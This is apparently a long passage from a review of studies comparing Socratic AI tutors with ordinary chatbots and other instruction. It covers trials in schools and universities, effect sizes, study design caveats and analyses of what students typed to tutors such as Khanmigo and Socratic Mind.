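In *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (Su, Zhang and Feng, 2026), 48 students in Hong Kong, aged 11 to 14, each solved one science problem with a Socratic chatbot and another with an ordinary one. They had 35 minutes for each problem. One problem was to find the dimensions of a box that would hold a set of ping-pong balls. Both chatbots ran on the same model and looked identical. One class used the ordinary chatbot first, and the other used the Socratic one first.

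Students exchanged more messages with the Socratic chatbot than with the ordinary one, and did a wider variety of things in them. They tended to tell the ordinary chatbot what to do. The researchers conclude that the Socratic chatbot led to more thinking, but part of the difference comes from how they measured thinking. The exchanges they counted included answering follow-up questions to recall a fact or to solve the problem, and students have few chances to do either with a chatbot that asks few questions.

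Students produced about equally good solutions with either chatbot. That can be read as a mild success for the Socratic one, because its students had to work out their solutions, while the ordinary chatbot would write one on request. But nobody tested the students afterward without a chatbot, so the study doesn't measure what they learned.

Degen (2026), in *AI-mediated instructional guidance*, found much the same with 65 students who were learning to write research questions. The study compared a chatbot that asked them to clarify and justify their drafts with one that had no teaching instructions and suggested wording or gave answers. Two raters scored the results. Quality improved somewhat with both chatbots, with no detectable difference between them. Students said the Socratic chatbot made them reflect, and they valued the other for its speed.

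### Six weeks in a robotics course

A single session may be too short to judge a Socratic tutor, since students need time to get used to it. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, followed graduate students through three labs over six weeks of a course on mobile robots at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. The main analysis covers the 66 of 172 enrolled students who came to the third lab.

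Each student was randomly assigned to one of two tutors, both running on GPT-5 with access to the course materials. The Socratic tutor answered requests with open-ended questions and didn't give solutions. The prompt-refinement tutor checked each request before helping. If the request was vague, or asked for a solution without any sign that the student was trying to understand, the tutor offered two better versions and answered only once the request was good enough. So neither tutor answered every request directly, as an ordinary chatbot would.

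Each lab gave students 75 minutes of programming, with a test before and after. Because everyone had the same amount of time, the Socratic tutor's drawback showed up in performance on the programming tasks. In the first lab, students using it did about 0.8 standard deviations worse than the other group. In the second and third labs, the two groups did equally well.

The test results favor the Socratic tutor only in the third lab, and by less than the headline figure suggests. Its students gained 0.72 SD more between the two tests than the other group did. But they had started 0.52 SD behind on the first test, so they finished only

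0.72 − 0.52 = 0.20 SD

ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce among 65 students. Students who happen to do badly on one test also tend to move back toward the average on the next, even if nobody teaches them anything. And the tests before and after the lab had different kinds of questions, so the gain is a change in position relative to the other students more than an amount learned. The first and second labs showed no difference in gains at all.

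#### When the tutor was gone

After the labs, students worked in teams of four on a three-week project. All of them could use an unrestricted version of the course chatbot, and 52 did. The researchers grouped these students by whether they mostly asked for code, help with errors, or explanations of how things worked.

Of the 29 students who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mostly asked for explanations and 2 mostly asked for help with errors. Of the 23 who had used the prompt-refinement tutor, 4 mostly asked for explanations and 8 for help with errors. The two groups had made similar requests in the third lab, so the difference appeared only after the tutors were removed. Teams with more students who asked for explanations also did better in a 45-minute oral exam on the theory behind their project.

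This finding is encouraging and unusual, because hardly any of these experiments looked at what students did later with a chatbot that would answer anything. But every group had a tutor, so we can't tell whether students learned good habits from the Socratic tutor or bad ones from the other. In the third lab, students copied word for word 17 of the 35 requests that the prompt-refinement tutor suggested, and students who rely on suggestions will struggle when the suggestions stop. The students in the project phase were also volunteers, and those who ask for explanations may care more about the course, which would raise their exam scores regardless of how they used the chatbot.

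The students themselves preferred the prompt-refinement tutor. They rated it about 0.5 SD higher for learning and 0.6 SD higher for writing useful requests.

### Study mode in a science class

*Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* reports the most favorable result, from an experiment that randomly assigned 90 tenth graders to a control group, argument-driven inquiry alone, or argument-driven inquiry with ChatGPT's study mode. In argument-driven inquiry, students investigate a question and then build and defend an argument from their evidence.

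Students who also had study mode gained more than both other groups in scientific argumentation and critical thinking, and they reported more confidence and mental engagement. They didn't reliably improve in self-regulation, which means planning and checking their own learning.

The experiment compares a lesson that includes an AI tutor, study mode, with the same lesson without one. It shows that adding study mode can help, but not that the help came from the questions. Study mode sometimes answers directly, and it could also respond to each student's arguments, which an ordinary chatbot could have done too.

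Argumentation, the skill tested in this experiment, may suit a questioning tutor especially well, though, because answering questions like "What evidence supports your claim?" is direct practice for the test. In the fence experiment, too, people answering the tutor's questions practiced the kind of equation that was later tested, and the gain appeared only on that kind. In the nuclear safety experiment, the test covered facts, and practice in reasoning was of little use.

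### Results by outcome

The table sorts the results by what the researchers measured. "Ahead" and "behind" refer to the tutor that asked questions.

| Outcome | Ahead | No clear difference | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with the tutor's help | | Su and colleagues; Degen; Brender and colleagues, labs 2 and 3 | Brender and colleagues, lab 1 |
| Tests of what students had practiced or studied | Asher and colleagues; *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms*; Brender and colleagues, lab 3 (gains only) | Blasco and Charisi; Brender and colleagues, labs 1 and 2 | MIT Media Lab |
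| Far transfer | | Asher and colleagues | |
| Time for the same problems | | | Asher and colleagues |

While students had access to the help, they never did better work with a questioning tutor than with the alternative. This is unsurprising, because the alternative would usually do some of the work for them. Results on later tests favored the questioning tutor in some cases and the alternative in others, including the largest effect, which came from the nuclear safety experiment.

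The results depend heavily on what the questioning tutor was compared with. Two of the three favorable test results come from comparisons with written feedback and with a lesson without AI, rather than with another chatbot. Students who used a questioning tutor did no better on tests than students whose chatbot gave answers, and in the nuclear safety experiment they did much worse. The robotics course falls between these two kinds of comparison, because its other tutor also made students work for an answer.

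Students' opinions follow a similar pattern. Students preferred the Socratic tutor when it was compared with written feedback. In Brussels and Seville, where the other chatbot gave direct answers, more students found the Socratic one unhelpful. Students may like being asked questions more than reading a page of explanation, but find the questions annoying when another chatbot would have answered straight away.

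### The missing test

Each of these experiments compared questions with something else, and none varied how leading the questions were. The questions also differed between experiments. The tutor in the robotics course asked open-ended questions throughout, while the fence tutor broke each problem into smaller and smaller pieces. Brender and colleagues note that their results may depend on how they set up their two tutors. Comparing the experiments can't settle which kind of question is better, because they also differ in subject, age of the learners, length and test.

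The missing experiment would compare a Socratic tutor that funnels with one that focuses. Both would use the same model and problems, allow the same amount of time, and reveal the answer at the same point. In the gate problem, the funneling tutor would begin by asking for the perimeter of a yard without a gate, and the focusing tutor would begin by asking, "How did you get your equation?" Some days later, students would solve new problems without a tutor, including some for which the practiced steps don't work. If funneling produces correct answers without understanding, the two groups should perform similarly in the chat, but the funneled students should do worse on the later test.

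Researchers can already change how much a tutor gives away. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) compares three chemistry tutors on their replies to stuck students. An ordinary tutor gave a direct answer in 50.7% of its replies, a guided tutor in 19.3%, and a third, instructed never to answer directly, in none. One exchange was about a cobalt sample with two isotopes, forms of the same element with different masses. The sample's average atomic mass is a weighted average of the two masses, so it has to lie between them. The ordinary tutor wrote out the whole procedure. The guided tutor told the student that the figure was an average and then asked a question. The third told the student to go back and test the idea.

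Counting direct answers doesn't measure how leading a tutor is, however. The ordinary tutor still asked a follow-up question in 62.7% of its replies, and a tutor that never states an answer can funnel a student to it. The missing test would require someone to read the conversations, or write the questions in advance, to make sure that the two tutors differed. The pre-written questions that Asher and colleagues suggest for saving money would help here, because an LLM can drift from open questions to narrow ones within a single chat.

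The test would also have to cover more than one model. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI and human tutors preparing people for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. In an early pilot with three AI tutors, gains were larger with short instructions. With two newer models, gains were larger with longer instructions, at 18.8 against 15.3 percentage points for one and 19.2 against 14.7 for the other. The researchers tested these groups at different times, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, but it is a reason not to assume that instructions that work well with one model will work well with the next.

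The main obstacle is probably size. Two tutors that both ask questions are likely to differ less in their effects than a tutor and a page of text do. Suppose the true difference is 0.2 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the typical chance variation has to be about 2.8 times smaller than the difference, so

√(2/n) = 0.2 ÷ 2.8, which gives n ≈ 392 students per group

That is almost 800 students, twice as many as in the fence experiment and about twelve times as many as in the robotics course. A trial of that size is feasible. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues randomly varied the type of AI feedback that 329 students received. A tutoring company with millions of users could recruit 800 students in a day.

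## Trials in schools and universities

In most experiments on questioning tutors, students use the tutor for an hour or two, and the researchers decide when they get help. In a real course, students can ignore the tutor, teachers can plan lessons around it or forget about it, and the exam may come weeks later. Researchers have now tested complete tutoring systems under these conditions, sometimes with thousands of students. The results range from gains of about a third of a standard deviation (SD) to exam scores 17% below those of students without AI.

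A school that adopts an AI tutor usually makes other changes at the same time, such as adding practice software, tablets, new lesson plans or set time for math, and a trial measures the combined effect of the tutor and these changes. To interpret a result, readers need to know whether the tutor mainly asked questions or explained, who started the conversations, and what the students without the tutor were doing.

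### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practiced math with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave answers on request. A second group used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the answer, and a third had no AI. Students in both AI groups started the conversation by asking for help. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

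Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. A student who would have scored 30 out of 100 alone would score about 44 with GPT Base and 68 with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, equivalent to a drop from 60 to about 50. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the group without AI.

The researchers conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm. But the tools also differed in accuracy, because GPT Tutor's prompt contained the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes, which GPT Base didn't have. Some of the harm may have come from wrong answers, and this experiment can't separate that from the effect of giving answers away.

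Students who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than students who had practiced alone. The hints may have supplied much of the reasoning, as the tutor did in the gate conversation when it told the participant to subtract 10. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor wouldn't give them answers. That explanation seems no more likely, because students who had lost interest would hardly have solved so many more problems.

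*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar split in a course on mathematical proofs. Of 153 students, 75 were randomly chosen to get early access to an AI support system, which raised their homework scores by 2.6 points after adjustment for earlier work. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they scored 2.5 points lower than the others, also after adjustment. That difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7, but they make it unlikely that the homework gain carried over.

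### A tutor one click away

Khanmigo asks questions and withholds answers, so it should avoid the harm that GPT Base did. *One Click Away* reports a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that tested whether Khanmigo also helps students learn. Students who were behind in math already attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. For most of the two-year trial, students had to click an icon or a "Tutor Me" button to start a conversation.

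In the first school year, the grade levels that used Khan Academy and Khanmigo gained 0.02 SD more than the others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In the second year they gained 0.08 SD more, and the difference over the two years averaged 0.06 SD a year. These figures include students who left the sessions partway through because they had improved enough. For a student who stayed for the whole second year, the estimated gain is 0.14 SD.

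#### Why the trial can't isolate the tutor

The chosen grades got Khan Academy's exercises, a learning path based on each student's latest test, about half an hour of practice a week on the platform, and Khanmigo. No group got Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the researchers couldn't isolate the tutor's effect. The comparison grades weren't a clean baseline either, because in 14 of the 18 schools they used other practice software in their sessions some or all of the time.

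The researchers therefore looked for a benchmark outside the trial. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated that an hour of practice adds 0.0047 SD on the same test, or 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Students with Khanmigo averaged 10.8 hours of practice in the second year, so practice alone predicts a gain between

10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD and 10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

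The actual gain was 0.08 SD, which practice alone could explain. But the range is wide, and if these classrooms were only average at turning practice into learning, about 0.03 SD of the gain would have come from Khanmigo or something else.

Differences among the students with Khanmigo also suggest that practice is the explanation. Students who mastered one more skill a week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for mastered skills. Nobody assigned students to practice or chat more, so these patterns could reflect differences in motivation.

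#### Students who don't ask

Nearly all the students (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once. In the second year, for which the researchers had detailed records, the median student practiced without writing to it at all on two days out of three. After making a mistake on an exercise, when a tutor should be most useful, the median student messaged Khanmigo only 17% of the time. Most messages were short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

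This low use makes it hard to learn anything about the tutor's quality. Suppose that Khanmigo would raise scores by 0.2 SD a year if students turned to it after every mistake, and that the benefit shrinks in proportion to use. At the median student's rate, the gain would be

0.2 × 0.17 ≈ 0.03 SD

The second-year estimate has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD either way. Even with a third group using Khan Academy alone, a trial of this size would probably have missed such a small contribution from the tutor. It could not have distinguished a good tutor that students rarely use from a poor one.

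Students had free use of the tutor, a teacher nearby and time set aside, so lack of access was probably not the obstacle. The researchers point out that asking for help takes effort now for an uncertain benefit later, and that struggling students are the least likely to ask. Students may also not know what to ask. They "usually don't know what they don't know," said Chung, who studies AI tutors for programming, in The Hechinger Report. Sal Khan told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the Khanmigo results had drawn attention to motivation.

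Low use is also common outside this trial. The median US user of Khan Academy practices for only a few hours a year, according to research that *One Click Away* cites. In a trial of a reading platform in US elementary schools, students used it for only minutes a week even though they had time dedicated to it. When the researchers assigned human tutors to encourage students, they used the platform more but learned no more.

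On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the Khanmigo chat open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the share of mistakes that led to a message didn't detectably change. The fuller redesign, in which the tutor offers help during practice, came after the trial ended.

### Help that arrives unasked

In their companion experiment, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave students help whether or not they asked for it. They built a practice platform, NUMI, and tried it in March 2026 with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in the same Tennessee district. Students used it for one class period and took a four-question test about a week later.

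All the students got videos, problems and immediate feedback, and some were randomly assigned to use NUMI's AI tutor as well. After a wrong answer, students without the tutor saw a worked solution. Students with it went through the solution step by step with the tutor after their first mistake, and after later mistakes they alternated between reading the solution and another walkthrough. They could also press a button for help with the first step. The tutor then asked a question with two options, one of them a plausible misconception, and explained which was right. Only the AI tutor differed between the groups, so the comparison was stricter than in the Khanmigo trial.

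Half of the students, again chosen at random, had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Oreopoulos and colleagues thought this would make students use the tutor to understand a problem instead of to get past it. The rule alone raised the share of students who got three in a row by 29 percentage points but didn't improve their results a week later. As with practice grades in Turkey, success during the session poorly predicted what students retained.

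After a mistake, students who had both the three-in-a-row rule and the AI tutor got their next answer right 8.5 percentage points more often than students with the rule alone, but they took nearly three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer. A week later, 40% of the students with both solved a problem like those in the first exercise, compared with 37% of those with the rule alone. If the tutor made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 15 (p = .065). The gap is only roughly 0.06 SD, but it is almost as large as the 4-point benefit of practicing that exercise at all. The two groups did equally well on the topic they hadn't practiced. Without the rule, the tutor made almost no difference to the later test.

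All the students with the NUMI tutor got automatic help after mistakes. No group had a version that waited for students to ask, so the experiment compares a tutor that helps automatically with no tutor at all and can't show how much making the help automatic added.

#### An AI tutor with a human editor

Eedi, a British math platform, also offers help after a mistake. When a student gets the first question of a unit wrong, it either shows a pre-written hint or opens a chat with a tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a seven-week trial of Google's LearnLM on Eedi in 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools.

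In one trial, 91 students were randomly assigned to receive hints and 74 to receive tutoring. Each tutoring session was also randomly assigned to have a human tutor write the messages alone or check messages drafted by LearnLM. LearnLM was prompted to ask Socratic questions and not reveal the answer. The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, usually to delete or change an emoji.

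| Share of students who answered correctly | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by LearnLM outscored those given hints by about 28 points on the second try, but by 10 points on the next topic. The next topic is the better measure of learning, because on the second try students answered the question they had just discussed. On the next topic, LearnLM's students outscored those of human tutors by 5.5 points, but the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

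This trial doesn't show how LearnLM would do on its own, because tutors edited its drafts, and 44% of their changes were to the pace of the questioning. LearnLM also had an advantage in diagnosing errors. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and LearnLM's prompt included the misconception behind the student's wrong option. A tutor given a written answer such as −4x − 12 = 20 has to guess why the student wrote it.

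The human tutors may also have changed how they taught during the trial, because the same people tutored with and without LearnLM. One said she used to try to identify a student's misconception herself, whereas LearnLM drafted questions about why the student chose an answer. If she began asking such questions in sessions without LearnLM, the gap between the two kinds of tutoring would have narrowed.

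In a US trial, an AI model suggested replies to human tutors as they worked. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that students whose tutors got suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, with the largest gains among students of lower-rated tutors. The tutors with suggestions asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. This is some of the better evidence that questioning helps in real tutoring, although the suggestions may also have improved other parts of the tutoring.

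### Lessons planned around a tutor

Students can't easily ignore an AI tutor when it delivers the whole lesson. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes, where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson with each method, and the researchers randomly assigned which lesson each student took with the tutor. Students learned about twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time.

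An active-learning class is a demanding comparison because active learning already does better than lectures. Kestin and colleagues built the tutor for the course on the same teaching principles as the classes, rather than just giving a chatbot a Socratic prompt. It led students through prepared problems one step at a time, with both questions and explanations. Students could also work at their own pace, which they can't do in a class. The test came right after the lesson, so it didn't measure what students remembered by the final exam.

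#### Sierra Leone

Google's LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI ran a much larger trial in Sierra Leone, which was announced in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). The technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covers 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8, in 48 classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, about half of the classes were randomly assigned to use Guided Learning, the questioning mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons. All the teachers received the same one-day training before they knew which classes would use Gemini.

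In this trial, teachers introduced the topic, gave students a first prompt to type in, and wrote questions on the chalkboard for them to ask next. Students worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes and helping to think, and the whole class then discussed what they had learned. About 76% of Gemini's messages were guiding questions, and 2% gave a direct solution.

Students in the Gemini classes learned 0.26 SD more, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Gemini replaced ordinary lessons, so the gain didn't come from extra math time. But the classes also worked in pairs and got tablets or computers, newly planned lessons and a field worker at each school who charged devices and fixed technical problems. Teachers described students rushing to class, and some of that excitement may have come from the new technology. Google tested its own product, though an outside company wrote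 and marked the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

Students who were already better at math gained more:

gain ≈ 0.25 + 0.195 × (starting math score, in SD above or below the middle)

A student who started 1 SD above the middle would gain about 0.45 SD, compared with only about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below. Asher and colleagues predicted something like this, arguing that guiding questions help little if even the smaller pieces are too hard. The technical report suggests that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held back weaker students, but its analysis found no sign that the benefit depended on reading scores.

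The gain came entirely from eighth graders. Those with Gemini learned about 0.35 SD more than those without it, while seventh graders with Gemini did about 0.08 SD worse. The seventh-grade drop may not be reliable, because only 16 of the classes were in that grade.

Rori, a simpler math tutor that students use through WhatsApp, produced an even larger gain in Ghana. *One Click Away* reports that it raised scores by about 0.36 SD in a trial in 11 schools. Here too, students used the tutor at scheduled times, in two sessions a week at school.

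### Whole courses at universities

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools with 7,200 students in ordinary university courses over three semesters, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They asked instructors to design tools for their own courses and helped the instructors build them. They randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later.

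The researchers compared each class with its own past, since some courses have harder exams than others. They took the change in exam scores in the classes that started immediately and subtracted the change in the classes that were waiting:

effect = (new score − old score, with AI) − (new score − old score, waiting)

If the average score rises from 70 to 74 in a class with AI and from 72 to 73 in a class still waiting for it, the effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points. On exams without AI, mostly on paper and supervised, the instructors' tools raised scores by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally and 0.32 SD when each student did. The margin of error is wide (0.06 to 0.59 SD for the second figure) because the 7,200 students were grouped into 44 classes, and the scores of students in the same class are not independent.

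Nineteen classes had coaching programs that used some form of Socratic questioning, 18 had tutors for practice or exam preparation, and others had simulated clients for students to interview or tools for finding course material. A typical class used its tools for about three purposes. Li and colleagues say that most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. But the trial was too small to tell which tools worked, so it is better evidence for a way of introducing AI than for any style of tutoring.

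One instructor changed the prompt several times, but the AI kept answering the discussion questions for students. Another said that some students used the tool a lot while the rest used it once. On average, the classes still did better, perhaps because some students used the tools heavily or because instructors changed their teaching in other ways while designing the tools.

#### Socratic homework

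Zabelina (2026), in *Structured AI Socratic Homework in Higher Education*, studied a quantitative course at the University of Pittsburgh where 76 students had to work through their spring homework problems with an AI tutor that asked repeated questions instead of giving direct answers. Zabelina compared them with the 84 students who had taken the course the previous fall and used a textbook publisher's homework platform. Both groups had the same instructor, grader, course materials and exams.

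The students with Socratic homework did 0.26 SD better. With groups of this size, a difference needs to be about 0.3 SD to rule out chance, so the result is encouraging but uncertain. Zabelina tested the difference and classed the two groups as equivalent.

Zabelina registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterward. But students weren't randomly assigned, and those who take a course in spring may differ from those who take it in fall. Both groups also took the same exams, so some spring students may have heard about the questions from friends who had already taken them. Zabelina revised the tutor's instructions over 12 rounds, so a teacher who writes one Socratic prompt and never revises it might get a different result.

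### Why the results differ

The table lists the main trials. The last column gives results on tests or exams without the AI.

| Trial | What the AI did | Who started the conversation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Gave answers | Student | Practice without AI | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | Student | Practice without AI | About the same |
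| *One Click Away* | Questioned | Student | Usual remedial lessons, often with software | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Questioned and explained | Software, after a mistake | Same platform with worked solutions | About +0.06 SD on one question |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Questioned, with a human editor | Platform, after a mistake | Human tutor alone | +5.5 points |
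| Kestin and colleagues | Questioned and explained | The lesson itself | Active-learning class | About twice the gain |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Mostly questioned | Teacher | Usual lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Varied, often questioned | Varied | Classes that waited a term | +0.26 to 0.32 SD |
| Zabelina | Questioned | Homework assignment | Previous semester's homework | +0.26 SD |

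Giving answers away probably explains the loss in Turkey, subject to the caveat about accuracy, but it can't explain why results differ so much among tutors that withhold answers. GPT Tutor, Khanmigo and Gemini's Guided Learning all withheld them, and their results ranged from no gain to a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation.

The results fit better with whether students had to start the conversation themselves. They had to with GPT Tutor and Khanmigo, and neither clearly improved on ordinary practice. The tutors that were built into a lesson or homework assignment, or that appeared after a mistake, all did at least somewhat better than the alternative, though several of those gains could be chance.

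Still, low use can't be the whole explanation. Students in Turkey clearly used GPT Tutor, since their practice scores more than doubled, but they learned no more than students without AI. NUMI's students got help after their mistakes without asking, yet gained only about 0.06 SD on one question, though they had just one class period to benefit. Students probably need to talk to a tutor for it to work, but what happens in the conversation matters too.

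Some of the differences between trials come from their comparison groups. The Sierra Leone trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons in a country where qualified teachers are scarce, and the gain was 0.26 SD. The gain from Khan Academy with Khanmigo was 0.06 to 0.08 SD over remedial sessions that often had their own practice software. The gain from NUMI was about 0.06 SD over students who had the same platform and worked solutions, but it was measured on a single question and could have been chance. A tutor has less to add when the alternative is better. The Harvard result doesn't fit this pattern, since its comparison class was a strong one, but its students were also tested immediately on a single lesson.

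Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that AI helps when teachers design it for their own students and harms when someone else imposes it. The trials in Sierra Leone and Pittsburgh fit this, because teachers there wrote the prompts. But Li and colleagues didn't include classes using a standard tool, so they didn't test the claim directly. An instructor who spends weeks designing a tutor also thinks hard about what students find difficult, which could improve the teaching even if no student opened the tutor.

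AI tutors may help students partly through the problems they choose, not only through conversation. Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm that chose each student's next programming problem, using signs such as how often students revised their code and the quality of their chats with the tutor. The algorithm raised scores on a certification exam by 0.15 SD, about twice the yearly gain from Khan Academy with Khanmigo, without changing how the tutor asked questions.

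## What students and AI tutors say to each other

Tutoring software stores every message, so researchers can read what an AI tutor asked and how students replied, which test scores don't show. Researchers who studied human tutors had to tape and transcribe sessions. So far, studies of AI tutors have mostly looked at the students' messages.

### What students typed to Khanmigo

In the Tennessee trial, scores rose about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy practice without the tutor. *One Click Away* also matched the messages of 563 students to their exercise logs from August 2025 to May 2026. It counted 100,017 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Students made mistakes in 56,362 sessions and messaged Khanmigo in 9,362 of those, about one in six, which is in line with the median student's 17%. When they wrote after a mistake, they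 typically sent three messages.

Students didn't write more as they got used to the tutor. Among those still in the remedial program, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes over the school year, but the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

The researchers sorted the messages into five kinds, using simple rules for the clicks and the numbers and a language model for the rest. The examples are paraphrases that keep the length, tone and math of the originals.

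| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Math question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Clicking a prewritten message shows that a student wanted help, but Khan Academy wrote the words. Excluding these clicks, about 52% of messages were bare answers (39.4 ÷ 75.8) and 19% contained a question or some reasoning.

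The researchers say their data can't show why students gave bare answers. Typing a number without explanation may be the least a student can do to keep the chat moving. It may also be all the tutor asked for. Khanmigo, for example, asked "What number is it pointing to?" about the short hand of a clock, and a number fully answers that question. Bare answers made up 39.4% of student messages. Counting them all as low effort means students were working on the math in only 14.5% of their messages, while counting them all as proper replies raises the share to 53.9%.

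Checking which question came before each answer would narrow that range. "Six" fully answers the question about the clock but is a poor answer to "How did you figure it out?" The published breakdown covers only the students' messages, so it doesn't show how many bare answers followed each kind of question.

The same gap affects the researchers' conclusion that students rarely ask a question or explain a step on their own initiative. Some of the 14.5% wasn't on the students' initiative either. In one example, a student asks whether the answer is 60, and Khanmigo confirms it and asks how the student got there. The student reasons that the angle is smaller than 90 degrees and all the other options are bigger, but only in response to Khanmigo's question.

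In a 2025 interview, Khan Academy's DiCerbo said some students in the chats answer and then ask their own questions, while many reply "I don't know" or, her favorite, "Bro, IDK" (Education Week (2025)). She sees these replies as a problem of effort. Some students may also have little reason to try. One student who demanded the answer in the Tennessee record said, "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again." That student apparently saw the exercise as something to get right the first time, and so saw no use in the tutor's questions after a wrong answer.

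### An exchange about a triangle

One of the paraphrased exchanges in *One Click Away* looks partly like funneling. A student types 48, and Khanmigo asks a focusing question about how the student got it. The student replies "6 x 8". Khanmigo praises the start, says that the student has found the area of a rectangle, and asks what to do next for triangles. The expected reply is presumably to halve 48, since a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height. Khanmigo has found the mistake for the student, who only has to remember one step.

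The student replies "2 rectangles". The student may think the shape splits into two rectangles, or may half remember that two matching triangles make one rectangle, which is the idea the problem needs. Khanmigo asks for the side lengths of each rectangle without checking what the student meant, and the student types "10, 6". Khanmigo says to take another look at the first rectangle, and the student types "2, 10". Nobody has mentioned triangles again, and the student may just be trying pairs of numbers.

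The exchange resembles a funnel because it starts with an open question and soon requires only numbers from the student. But a tutor that funnels normally keeps to its own method, and Khanmigo dropped the triangle method to follow the student's words. It did so without finding out what the student meant. The researchers cut some repeated turns and didn't include the figure, so the full conversation may have made more sense.

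### Longer answers in a programming course

Students wrote much more to Socratic Mind, a tool from Georgia Tech that questions them about material they have already studied. An instructor writes the opening questions, the answers to look for, and a list of common misconceptions. The tool then asks follow-up questions until the student's explanation is clear enough. Students can type or speak.

*Socratic Mind* (Lee, Hung and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool in an online introductory programming course at Georgia Tech, where students could earn extra credit by completing an assignment with it. The 171 students in the analysis sent an average of 84 messages each, of about 37 words, and typically took 72 minutes. In Tennessee, by contrast, most messages were clicks or answers of a word or two. But the Georgia Tech students were college volunteers earning extra credit, and their task was to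 explain things. The analysis also left out most of the 579 enrolled students, including those who never tried the assignment.

The tutor in the gate conversation explained the equation once the participant had it right, whereas Socratic Mind asks the student for the explanation. When a student correctly repairs some faulty code, it might reply, "Exactly right! And why do we get this specific error message?" But the same message then asks which property of strings (pieces of text) the error points to, which gives away that the reason is a property of strings. Human tutors in the recordings from the 1990s also gave away part of the answer in their questions.

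#### Which features went with engagement

Lee and colleagues compared the tool's logs with students' ratings of their own engagement in an end-of-semester survey. The number of messages had no reliable link with any rating, and the links found for other measures were weak. Students who wrote longer messages reported slightly more interest and more thinking, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.18. Those who spoke more of their answers gave higher ratings for interest, participation and thinking (0.20 to 0.26). Students who spent longer on the assignment reported less thinking (−0.18).

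Message length is also a doubtful sign of effort. Students' average message length correlated more than twice as strongly with pasting in large blocks of text (0.42) as with engagement. The pasted text could have been the student's own code or another chatbot's answer. Students who spoke more pasted less, which may partly explain why speaking looks better.

Quiz scores fell by about 12 points as the course got harder, but by 3.3 points less for students who had done the assignment. The assignment had no detectable benefit on the tests, where students had to write programs. Lee and colleagues expected this because they had based the assignment on the quiz topics. In one of the two groups, students who believed they had learned more did worse on the quiz and the test that followed, with correlations of −0.30 and −0.35.

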